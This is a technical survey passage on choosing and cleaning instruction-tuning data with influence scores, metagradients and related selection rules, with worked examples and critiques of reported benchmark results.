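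| Method | Image classifier, 50 replays | 100 replays | Language model, 50 replays | 100 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query per replay | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

SPELL is the best of these, but with a fifth of the replays it achieves only about half the LDS of the exact scores. MAGE has a much smaller total error than SPELL but a lower LDS, because queries with large metagradients dominate the total error, while LDS counts every query equally. Such queries also dominate the average query loss, so a few of them can largely determine which examples look helpful for the whole set.

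### Selecting instruction data with metagradients

Engstrom and colleagues make many small changes to the data and compute new metagradients after each one, rather than relying on one set of scores for a large change.

1. Start with a random training set, recorded as a count for every example in the pool. A count of 0 leaves the example out and a count of 2 includes it twice.
2. Train on that set. At a step 150 steps before the end, add the loss of every pool example with a weight of 0. This doesn't change the training, but it makes it possible to take a derivative with respect to each weight, even for examples outside the current set.
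3. Compute the metagradient of the query loss with respect to these weights.
4. Pick a random 20% of the pool. Raise the count by one for helpful examples and lower it by one for misleading ones, never below 0.
5. Train again on the new set and repeat.

The weights enter at only one step, so the derivatives only have to go back through the last 150 steps. This takes less computation and, given what Lee and colleagues found, probably makes the scores more reliable. But the score measures the effect of seeing an example late in training, and the method assumes that this is a good guide to its effect at other times.

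They tested the method on Gemma-2B with the LESS pool. The query sets had only 57 examples for MMLU and 23 for BBH. They used another 228 and 46 examples, respectively, to choose the settings and the number of rounds.

| Training data | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 41.8% | 35.2% |
| Selected by metagradients | 42.5% | 36.7% |

Metagradient selection did best on both tasks, but the margins are small. The BBH test has 920 questions, so a gain of 1.5 points is 14 more correct answers, which could easily be chance. On MMLU, which has 18,721 test questions, the 1.3-point gain over the full pool is more convincing than the 0.7-point gain over LESS. The comparison lacks a random subset of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing the right examples. It also omits TyDiQA, where LESS had its clearest wins over the full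 pool, because there were too few query examples.

Overfitting is another concern, since the method adjusts 270,679 counts to lower the loss on a few dozen queries. Engstrom and colleagues found that validation loss improved at first, but the gap between it and the query-set loss widened with each round. The method had a much larger advantage on DataComp, a benchmark for choosing image–text training data, where it had far more query examples. It beat the previous best entry there by about as much as that entry beat random data.

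Deng and colleagues instead select data during a single training run. At each step, they draw a batch of candidates, predict how each would affect the query loss $K$ steps later, and train only on the best ones. With $K = 0$, they consider only the immediate effect. A larger $K$ accounts for more of the later training but accumulates more error. On a small digit classifier, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. For Llama 3.2-1B, they used $K = 2$ to select from samples of Alpaca and the Tulu 3 data, and measured the query loss on dialogue summaries (SAMSum) for Alpaca and on TyDiQA for Tulu 3. The selected data gave a loss at least as low as data selected using a full run. They didn't measure task scores, so the result doesn't yet show that looking ahead improves the tuned model's answers.

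## Turning scores into a training set

Scoring a pool produces a table with a row for each candidate example and a column for each query. A selection rule uses this table to choose a training set within the budget, and different rules can choose quite different examples from the same scores. Most rules treat an example's score as fixed, although the example's effect depends on what else is in the training set.

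Suppose the pool has five candidates, the query set has three queries and the budget is three examples.

| Candidate | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Average | Maximum | Maximum after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 1.94 |
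| E | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 1.91 |

Ranking by average score selects A, B and C, which mostly help with the first query. This may still be a reasonable choice, because if influences added up, these three would lower the total loss over the queries by 2.9, compared with 2.2 for A, D and E. A developer who prefers A, D and E must either care about balance between the queries or doubt that influences add up.

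The maximum rule ranks each candidate by its best score on any query. In LESS, Xia and colleagues apply a version of this rule to subtasks instead of single queries, to find examples that help with at least one subtask. In the table, the maximum rule also selects A, B and C, because their scores on the first query are higher than any of D's or E's scores.

Round-robin selection goes through the queries in turn and takes the best remaining candidate for each, which gives A, D and E. Ivison and colleagues adopted this rule after it worked best in their pilot experiments. Every query gets the same number of picks, even if few candidates in the pool help with it. With 10,000 places and the eight queries they use for GSM8K, each query gets 1,250 picks, and the later picks may be only loosely related to the query.

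Standardising puts the queries on a common scale by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The first column has a standard deviation of 0.37 and the other two about 0.15, so D's 0.5 on the second query now counts for more than A's 0.9 on the first. The maximum rule then selects A, D and E. Standardising makes sense if the differences in scale are an artefact of the scoring method, but it discards useful information if the first query's scores are larger because the pool can lower the loss on that query more.

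### Balancing several abilities

Differences in scale matter most when a developer wants one model to do well on several tasks. Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples from their pool of 5.8 million for a mixture of tasks, using similarity between hidden states instead of influence. They gave each example one score per task, the highest it received within that task. Selecting examples by their average score across tasks produced a model with a mean performance of 47.9, while picking the top-scoring remaining example for each task in turn produced one with 50.9. Similarities were consistently higher for GSM8K than for AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, so averaging probably favoured examples suited to GSM8K.

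Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, found the same problem with LESS scores. Their selection rule, BIDS, standardises the scores and, as it selects examples, keeps checking which queries the selected set serves worst.

1. Standardise every column of the score table.
2. Average the rows of the examples selected so far.
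3. Subtract this average from the row of each remaining candidate and record the largest difference.
4. Add the candidate with the largest recorded difference, and repeat until the budget runs out.

In the five-candidate table, BIDS picks D first because it has the highest standardised score. D scores poorly on the first query, so A offers the largest improvement next, at 2.14 compared with 2.04 for E. BIDS picks E third, which gives the same set as round-robin.

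Dai and colleagues tested BIDS on UltraInteract, a pool of about 289,000 reasoning examples, with Llama 3 8B. They report average scores over seven benchmarks covering code, maths, logic, knowledge and instruction-following.

| Selection rule | 5% of pool | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.4 | 44.9 | 45.7 |
| Maximum over tasks (LESS) | 43.9 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| Sum over queries | 44.2 | 44.6 | 44.9 |
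| Maximum over queries | 44.2 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Maximum over queries, standardised | 44.3 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| BIDS | 44.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |

BIDS has the highest average at every budget, but its advantage comes largely from one benchmark, IFEval. At the 10% budget, it beats random selection by 5.6 points on IFEval, which accounts for 0.8 of the 1.1-point difference in their averages. At 15%, its average over the other six benchmarks is slightly below that of random selection.

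Dai and colleagues also recorded which task each example selected by LESS influenced most. At the 10% budget, this was MMLU for 9,304 of about 28,900 examples and IFEval for only 280. The model trained on these examples scored 0.2 points lower on MMLU than one trained on randomly selected examples, but 1.5 points higher on IFEval. The MMLU result supports their argument that high influence scores don't imply much room for improvement. The IFEval result suggests that these counts are a poor guide to which tasks need more examples.

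The paper claims that training on 15% of the data can beat training on the full pool. After four epochs on the BIDS selection, the model averaged 47.1, compared with 46.9 after one epoch on all the data and 46.7 after four. This advantage also depends on IFEval. On the other six benchmarks, one epoch on the full pool gave an average of 51.8, compared with 51.0 for BIDS. In this experiment, the number of epochs mattered more than BIDS's iterative step. Going from one epoch to four raised the BIDS average by 1.0 point, while the iterative step added at most 0.4 points to plain standardisation.

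### Matching the query set

Optimal transport treats selection as a matching problem. It divides a fixed amount of mass equally among the queries and the same total equally among the selected examples, then finds the way to move the mass from one group to the other with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for each move depends on how far apart the two items are. A subset scores well only if its examples cover the whole query set, since three examples near the same query can't all be matched to it.

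In the five-candidate table, we can define the distance between an example and a query as 1 minus the example's score for that query. The best matching for A, B and C pairs A with the first query, C with the second and B with the third, for an average distance of 0.6. The best matching for A, D and E has an average distance of 0.4, the lowest of any three candidates.

Searching all subsets is impossible for a real pool, so practical rules approximate the matching. Nayak and colleagues describe a version that splits each query's mass equally among its $K$ nearest candidates and keeps the candidates that receive the most in total. Another version gives less mass to candidates in crowded regions, which reduces near-duplicates. Unbalanced optimal transport allows some mass to go unmatched, at a penalty, so an unusual query doesn't force the selection of unsuitable examples. In Nayak and colleagues'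 controlled comparison, the best rule varied with the budget and the pool.

They also prove an upper bound on the target-task loss that falls as the transport distance between the selected set and the query set falls. The bound also includes the training error on the selected set and the distance between the query set and the real task. It assumes a convex loss, which language models don't have. So the bound gives a reason to try matching the query set, but it doesn't guarantee that the closest set trains the best model.

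*TAROT* (Feng, Nie and colleagues, 2024) argues that a few dominant directions distort the distances between gradients. The method uses a random projection to reduce the number of entries in each gradient, "whitens" the gradients so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then scales each gradient to length 1. To build the training set, it adds each query's nearest candidate, then its second-nearest, and so on. If the next group doesn't fit in the budget, it adds only the candidates from that group that should reduce the transport distance most.

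### Duplicates and group effects

Scores calculated from each example's own gradient can't account for overlap between examples, so two copies of a helpful example each get full credit for the same improvement. Deduplication removes exact copies, but differently worded examples that teach the same thing can also have nearly identical gradients.

The error can be large. The model trained on examples 1, 2 and 9 predicts 4, and its loss on a query at 2 is 2. Adding copies of example 1 moves the prediction towards the query.

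| Copies of the 1 added | Predicted fall in loss, summed influence | Predicted fall with interaction term | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.88 |

Each copy has an estimated influence of 2, so the sum for two copies predicts that the loss will fall by 4, even though it starts at 2. The second copy actually lowers the loss by 0.46 and the third by 0.20.

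Summed scores tend to overestimate the benefit of adding similar examples and underestimate the effect of removing them, as in the earlier case of removing the 1 and the 2 together.

Summed influence scores can still rank groups of examples well by the effect of removing them. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five datasets, then retrained them without selected groups of examples. They built 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. To make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, they filled many groups with examples that had similar features or gradients, or a large influence on the same test example. Even so, the rank correlation between summed influence and the actual effect was between 0.89 and 0.99. The sums usually had the right sign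 but were too small, except when estimating how removing groups scored as misleading would affect test loss.

This is encouraging for comparing whole data sources, but less so for selecting a small subset, which means discarding most of the data. Koh and colleagues removed at most a quarter of it. They also constructed counterexamples in which the correlation does not hold, even for these simple models.

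### Adding an interaction term

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) corrects for overlap by keeping the second-order term in the change in query loss. For a set $S$ added to $N$ existing training examples, the estimated fall in the query loss $f$ is

$$I(S) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f^\top u_i \;-\; \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S} u_i^\top H_f\, u_j.$$

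Here $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i)$ is the direction in which example $i$ shifts the parameters, up to sign, and $H_f$ is the Hessian of the query loss. The first sum is ordinary influence. The second sum is large when many examples shift the parameters in similar directions. In classification, it normally penalizes a pair of similar inputs if they have the same label and rewards the pair if they have different labels, because a contrasting pair helps locate the boundary between classes.

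Finding the best set exactly is again too hard, so the selection procedure starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the candidate with the largest gain:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\nabla f^\top u_i - \frac{u_i^\top H_f\, u_S}{N} - \frac{u_i^\top H_f\, u_i}{2N}\right),$$

where $u_S$ is the sum of the shifts from examples already selected. The middle term lowers the gain for a candidate that repeats what they do. The vectors $u_i$ and $H_f u_i$ don't change during selection, so the developer computes them once.

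The table of copies shows that this correction also has limits. Its estimate for two copies is much better than the sum, but for three it wrongly predicts that the last copy raises the loss. The formula assumes that every copy shifts the prediction by the same amount, but each copy shifts it less than the one before.

The paper tested the estimate on groups of similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and small model. In all six, the estimate had a higher rank correlation with actual retraining than summed influence did, by up to 0.67. The correction that Basu and colleagues proposed was unstable in the same test. For images of handwritten digits, selecting by summed influence at small budgets favored a few classes, and classifiers trained on the selected images did worse than those trained on random ones. With the interaction term, the classes were as balanced as in a random sample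 and the test loss was lower.

For instruction tuning, the paper used the pool from the LESS experiments. For each of seven tasks, it selected 13,534 examples, or 5% of the pool, to train Llama 3.1 8B. The table lists four of the tasks and the average over all seven. AQuA consists of multiple-choice algebra problems, HellaSwag tests commonsense completion, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension.

| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | HellaSwag | SQuAD | Average of seven |
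|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Summed influence | 19.4 | 20.6 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| Representation similarity (RDS+) | 58.4 | 24.7 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
| Influence with interaction term | 52.7 | 30.9 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

The comparison between summed influence and the full method is the most informative because the two differ only in the interaction term. The term adds 9.5 points on average and turns a method that is worse than random on six of seven tasks into one that is better on all seven. Some of this gain may have little to do with redundancy, because the last term in the selection formula penalises every candidate with a large shift, even one unlike anything already selected. It could therefore be correcting the bias towards short responses with large gradients.

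The low average for LESS is mostly due to AQuA, where it scored 8.8%. Guessing among the five options would score about 20%, so many answers probably had the wrong format. On the other six tasks, LESS averages 69.9, compared with 69.4 for random selection and 72.8 for the method with the interaction term.

### Submodular selection

A rule can also penalise similarity directly, without deriving the penalty from the loss. Such rules usually use a submodular function, which assigns a value to every set of examples. The function has diminishing returns, meaning that adding an example to a set never increases the value by more than adding the same example to one of its subsets.

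Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, use such a function for very small budgets. Their method, QSGS, starts with LESS-style scores but gives more weight to early checkpoints. It then repeatedly adds the candidate $x$ with the largest

$$\sum_{q} I(x,q) - 2\lambda \sum_{x'\in S} w(x,x'),$$

where $w$ measures how similar the gradients of two candidates are and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

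Suppose A, B and C in the five-candidate table have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and all other pairs have a similarity of zero. A and B tie for first place with a total score of 1.0, so the rule takes A first. With $\lambda = 0.3$, B's value drops to 0.46, so the rule next selects D, at 0.7, and then E, at 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, B keeps a value of 0.82 and the rule selects A, B and D. In the experiments, a small penalty gave the best results, excluding near-duplicates without overriding relevance to the queries.

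After selecting examples, QSGS finds the part of the average query gradient that no combination of the selected gradients can reproduce. The warmup model generates new examples, and QSGS adds up to ten whose gradients best match that part.

On the LESS pool with Llama 2 7B, the advantage over LESS on MMLU grows as the budget shrinks.

| Budget | Random | LESS | QSGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
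| 1% | 45.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 |
| 0.5% (about 1,350 examples) | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 |

The redundancy penalty explains a little over half of the 2.7-point gap at 0.5%. The modified scores alone, with ordinary top-ranked selection, reach 45.9. The penalty raises this to 47.4, and the synthetic examples raise it to 47.9. Across three models and three tasks, QSGS beats LESS in all nine comparisons, by 1.6 points on average.

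Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues also emphasise that QSGS matches or nearly matches the full pool on Mistral 7B. This is less impressive on MMLU and BBH, where QSGS scores 60.4 and 53.2, below the 62.4 and 54.9 that Xia and colleagues measured for Mistral without any instruction tuning. Matching the full pool on these tasks means lowering the scores about as much with fewer examples. On TyDiQA, QSGS improves on the untuned model, scoring 57.5 compared with 49.6.

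Some ways of encouraging variety fail. Facility location, another submodular function, scores a set by how close each query is to its nearest selected example. In the five-candidate table, A, D and E together have the highest score for every query, so adding B or C to them does not raise the set's value. With the small MMLU query set, no remaining example raised the value after about ten selections. The rest of the choices were effectively random, and the model did worse than with ordinary top-ranked selection. The QSGS penalty also stopped working with full-length gradients, because nearly all pairs had a similarity close to zero. Shortening the gradients to 1,024 numbers gave the best result.

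Redundancy may not be the main weakness of LESS, because another method improves on it while deliberately choosing similar examples. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents this method, G2IS, which uses principal component analysis to find the main directions among the query gradients and starts from a training example close to one of them. It then keeps adding the example most similar to the last one added, rejecting candidates whose gradients point against that of any example already selected, or that pull the set too far from the query direction. Across three pools, three models, five tasks and two budgets, G2IS beat LESS in 89 of 90 comparisons and tied in the other. Avoiding conflicts between examples, or representing the query set by more than its average gradient, may therefore matter as much as avoiding repetition.

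### Influence Distillation: weights and landmarks

Influence Distillation starts by giving each example a weight instead of deciding whether to include it. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, consider one gradient step on the weighted pool and ask which weights $w$ would lower the query loss most. To second order, this means minimizing

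$$-p^\top w + \frac{\eta}{2}\,w^\top Q\,w + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = n.$$

The vector $p$ contains the similarity between each example's gradient and the query gradient, $Q$ contains interactions between pairs of examples, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $n$ is the pool size. Without the constraints and the $\lambda$ term, the weights can be negative or very large, and in a small linear model they stopped being useful after one step. A larger $\lambda$ spreads the weight over more examples, so the developer adjusts it until the number of examples with a weight above zero equals the budget.

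In practice, Nikdan and colleagues drop $Q$ because the learning rate makes it negligible. The solution is then

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{p_i - \tau}{\lambda}\right),$$

where the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights add up to $n$. The examples with positive weights are simply those with the highest scores. With the average scores from the five-candidate table and $\lambda = 0.043$, A and B each get a weight of about 1.92, C gets 1.15, and D and E get zero. Nikdan and colleagues don't use the weights during training either, because doing so brought no improvement. To cover different queries, they compute scores for each query separately and select by round-robin.

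Nikdan and colleagues can drop $Q$, even though the interaction term gave a large gain in the Llama 3.1 experiment, because they model one small step, in which two examples hardly affect each other. The interaction-aware method estimates the result of retraining, and overlap that is negligible in one step can build up over a whole run.

Influence Distillation reduces the computation needed for scoring. It computes full gradients only for 4,096 randomly chosen "landmark" examples and estimates the other scores from them.

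1. Train the model briefly on 10,000 random examples.
2. Compute an inexpensive embedding for every example in the pool, by measuring how the output of the first four transformer blocks responds to two random changes in their parameters.
3. Approximate each example's embedding as a weighted combination of the landmarks' embeddings.
4. Compute the landmarks' influence scores from their gradients, and combine them with the same weights to estimate each example's score.

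The method expresses an example's embedding as a combination of landmark embeddings and assumes that the same combination of landmark gradients approximates the example's gradient. This assumption held poorly for existing embeddings, so Nikdan and colleagues designed their own. Individual gradient estimates can be poor as long as their errors average out.

They selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of six tasks. The table shows the average gain over random selection.

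| Model | RDS+ | Influence Distillation | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.85 | +2.30 | +2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.65 | +0.77 | +0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +4.28 | +6.52 | +7.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.28 | +0.18 | 0.00 |

Influence Distillation beats RDS+ on three of the four models. Nearly all of the large gain for Qwen2.5 1.5B comes from SQuAD, where random selection scored 16.5 and Influence Distillation scored 54.4, with a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. The gain for Qwen2.5 3B is too small to mean much.

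Scoring took 2.9 to 3.5 times less computation than RDS+, excluding the warmup training, which RDS+ doesn't need. Including one pass over the 10,000 warmup examples, by the paper's way of counting, would reduce the saving for Llama 2 7B from about 3.2 times to 2.2 times. The saving would be larger for a bigger pool because the same warmup would be a smaller part of the total.

### How much data to keep

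After ranking the examples, researchers usually keep either a fixed percentage of the pool or a fixed number of examples. A percentage keeps more examples as the pool grows, so 5% is 13,534 examples from the LESS pool but about 290,000 from a pool of 5.8 million. Ivison and colleagues kept 10,000 examples in their single-task experiments, which is 5% of their small pool and 0.17% of their large one. A fixed number makes training time predictable. Training on 10,000 examples took them about half an hour on one H100 GPU.

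Selecting the top 5% of examples is a convention. Xia and colleagues used it in LESS, and later researchers adopted it partly to compare their results with LESS. The scores don't show a boundary between useful and useless data at 5%. *In2Core* (San Joaquin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on 50% of the data gave performance similar to training on all of it. Zhao, Du and colleagues compared budgets of 1% and 5% and stress that the smaller one often did better. In their results for G2IS, 1% did better in 21 of 45 comparisons and 5% in the other 24, so neither was clearly preferable.

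A cut at zero has a better theoretical basis, because it keeps every example scored as helpful. However, it may exclude nothing. All five candidates in the worked table would pass, as would the whole LESS pool for MMLU. Overlap also makes many positive scores too high once similar examples are in the set. After standardising, zero is the pool's average score on a query, so a cut there would remove some helpful examples if most of the pool is helpful.

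TAROT can instead choose the size from the data. Feng and colleagues split the query set into ten parts, select the nearest candidates for one part, and measure the transport distance from the selected examples to the other nine. They keep adding candidates until that distance rises, repeat this for each part, and combine the ten selections. Checking against queries not used in the selection guards against fitting a few queries too closely, but it requires a reasonably large query set. The LESS experiments had only nine queries for TyDiQA, too few to split into ten parts. The chosen size also minimizes a distance between gradients, so it may not give the best task score.

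## Finding and removing misleading examples

Developers can also use influence scores to remove only the examples that make the model worse, keeping most of the dataset. Which examples they find depends on whether the scores measure harm to good responses, support for bad ones, or how poorly an example fits the rest of the data.

### What each signal catches

The most direct sign that a training example is misleading is a negative score on a query set of good responses. Wrong answers and badly formatted responses can raise the loss on these queries, but so can good examples of another task, just as the training example at 9 was misleading for the query at 2. The score also misses harm that the query set doesn't cover. For instance, training a model on dangerous medical advice may not affect its loss on school maths problems.

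A developer who knows which behaviour to prevent can instead use responses that show it, such as helpful answers to dangerous requests, as the query set. A high positive score then marks a misleading example, because it means that training on the example makes the unwanted behaviour more likely. This can expose examples that look harmless to a reader. But examples that share only the topic, format or writing style of the unwanted responses can also get high scores.

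Self-influence, an example's estimated influence on its own loss, needs no query set. In TracIn's version it is the squared length of the example's gradient, multiplied by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints:

$$\text{Self}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\|\nabla \ell(z;\theta_i)\|^2$$

The value is large when the rest of the data does little to help the model predict the example. This applies both to mislabelled examples and to correct but rare ones, such as the only Welsh poem in an English dataset.

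The model trained on 1, 2 and 9 shows the problem. The table gives exact self-influences, computed by retraining, first for that dataset and then for one with three copies of the 9.

| Example | Self-influence with one 9 | Self-influence with three 9s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 15.6 | 2.5 each |

With one 9, the 9 has the highest self-influence. Its score is the same whether it is a typing error for 0.9 or a correct measurement of an unusual case, and removing a correct measurement leaves the model with no information about such cases. With three 9s, each has a low self-influence because the model can still learn that value from the other two, and the 1 now ranks first. So self-influence is good at finding isolated errors, but it can miss an error that an annotator made repeatedly and flag the correct examples that contradict it.

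Response length adds a further bias in instruction tuning. Short responses tend to have large gradients, so many would probably rank near the top whether or not they contain mistakes.

The best-known test of self-influence, in the 2020 paper *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used images. Google researchers took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which have ten classes, and changed the labels of 10% of them to the incorrect class that a trained model scored highest. Training on the altered labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. When the researchers ranked the images by TracIn self-influence, the first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. When they used influence functions instead, the first 20% contained fewer than half. Both methods used only the network's last layer in this test.

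That is a good ranking, but the first 20% is 10,000 images, and only a little over 4,000 of those had wrong labels. A developer who deleted them all would lose nearly 6,000 correctly labelled images. The researchers assumed that a person would inspect the list, and in their accuracy test they corrected the wrong labels instead of deleting the images. Different checkpoints also exposed different errors. An early one ranked many mislabelled deer and frogs highly, and a later one ranked more mislabelled trucks highly.

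### Where to set the cut-off

A cut-off at zero can remove too much when a developer is cleaning a dataset, even though it may exclude nothing when they are selecting data. Most examples have almost no effect on any given query set, so small estimation errors push many harmless ones below zero. The cut-off works even less well when the queries show unwanted behaviour, because almost any fluent English text may slightly lower the loss on an unsafe response in English. A cut-off at zero could then remove most of the dataset.

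Removing a fixed percentage is simpler, but the developer has to guess how many examples are bad. If 1% of the data is bad and the developer removes 10%, at least nine in ten of the removed examples will have been fine. Alternatively, people can read the ranked list from the top and stop when they find few further errors.

How much reading this takes depends on precision, the share of flagged examples that are really bad. Recall is the share of bad examples that the cut-off catches. If a fraction $\pi$ of the data is bad, and the cut-off catches a fraction $r$ of the bad examples and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the good ones, then

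$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Jørgensen and colleagues provide realistic values for $r$ and $f$. They relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s in a set of handwritten 4s and 9s, trained a small network to tell the two digits apart, and averaged each training image's influence on the test images the network got wrong. With one cut-off, they flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones. About one label in ten was wrong, so roughly 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled. The table applies these values of $r$ and $f$ to 100,000 examples.

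| Bad examples | Bad examples caught | Good examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 360 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 396 | 69% |
| 100 | 90 | 400 | 18% |
| 10 | 9 | 400 | 2% |

If 10,000 of the 100,000 examples were bad, a developer could delete everything above the cut-off without reading it. With only 10 bad examples, the same detector would produce a shortlist of about 400 for someone to read, which is still much less work than reading all 100,000. Jørgensen and colleagues could see which cut-off worked because they had introduced the errors themselves. To find that out, other developers have to check a sample by hand or plant some known errors.

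The scores worked less well in their second experiment, which used chest X-rays. They flipped 20% of the positive labels for one condition to negative. Flipped scans had more harmful scores on average, but correct scans often had harmful scores too. For one misclassified scan, only three of the ten most harmful training scans had flipped labels, compared with the one or two expected from random picks. Some of the others merely contained odd patterns or artefacts, so correct but unusual examples are a problem in practice as well as in theory. Computing the curvature for only the last layer may also have weakened the result.

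People can also check examples before the scoring. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, mixed up to 97 unsafe examples into about 41,600 ordinary conversations. A safety classifier, Llama Guard, first picked out fewer than 200 candidates, and people discarded its false alarms. The confirmed examples then became the query set, and LESS-style scores ranked the whole dataset to find other examples like them. In their tests, this improved detection by up to 7.5% over the best existing classifiers, and models retrained on the filtered data were safer. (They put the share of unsafe data below 0.025%, but their own counts give about 0.2%.)

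### Pruning preference data

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested removing examples from human preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with the better one labeled. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, whose scores provide a training signal for a language model. Reward model training is a different step from instruction tuning, but its data is noisy, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of it is unreliable.

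One study trained Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. It left out the original posts to save compute, so the model could not check the summaries against them, which presumably made many labels look like noise. The study used conjugate gradient to estimate each pair's influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the pairs with the most harmful average scores, and retrained the model from the start.

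Using influence functions to remove 10% of the pairs raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on all of them. The gain was not statistically significant, since the margin of error with 1,000 test pairs is about three percentage points. The evidence that influence functions beat the alternatives is somewhat better. When 10% of the pairs were removed, influence functions did better than random removal, while gradient similarity without curvature did about as well as random removal.

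Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also removed the pairs ranked most helpful by each method, which should lower accuracy more when the method is better. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence function reduced it only to about 56%. They conclude that curvature helps to find harmful examples but not helpful ones. They tentatively suggest that helpful examples lie in flat regions of the loss, where the inverse Hessian changes little, and that harmful ones lie on steep slopes, where they contradict the rest of the data.

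The comparison of the two rankings doesn't fit this explanation. If curvature hardly matters for helpful examples, the two methods should pick similar ones, but their agreement on the best pairs was close to chance. Their agreement on the worst pairs was strong, so it is odd that removing those pairs helped with only one method. The result comes from one small dataset and one model, so the conclusion about curvature needs a larger test.

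### Toxic text: scoring tokens instead of documents

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found that filtering training data by standard influence scores did little to reduce toxicity. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score every document by its influence on a set of toxic completions. They then retrained the model without the highest-scoring documents. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

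Coalson and colleagues found two reasons why influence scores can fail to identify toxic text. High-scoring documents often contain many common tokens, such as "the" or punctuation, that have nothing to do with toxicity. Also, a single score for a long document either misses a short toxic passage or flags the harmless text around it. Their method, IF-Guide, changes the scoring, the selection and the training.

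1. Compute the average gradient on toxic queries and subtract the average gradient on non-toxic ones. This removes most of what the two sets share, such as ordinary grammar.
2. Use the difference as the query gradient and calculate a score for every token. This is possible because a document's loss is the sum of its token losses.
3. Treat tokens in the top 1% of scores as toxic. Rank documents by both the number of such tokens and their total score, so that documents with a single stray token come last.
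4. Go down this ranking and select the toxic tokens together with the token on either side of each, until the selection reaches 2% of all tokens.
5. Leave the selected tokens in the data, but train the model to give them a low probability.

With $T$ as the set of selected tokens in a document, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j \notin T} \log P(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log P(x_j \mid x_{<j}),$$

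where $\lambda$, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The table gives results for the larger Pythia-1B. The toxicity column is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better, and the last column is accuracy at predicting the final word of a passage.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity | Final-word accuracy |
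|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Documents with banned words removed | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Documents removed by a toxicity classifier | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduces toxicity far more than either filter, but it noticeably lowers quality. The filters remove text while IF-Guide penalises it, so the table doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from better detection. The same classifier also picked the toxic queries and graded the completions. With a second classifier, made for subtler forms of toxicity, the drop was smaller but still large, from 56% to 23% of prompts.

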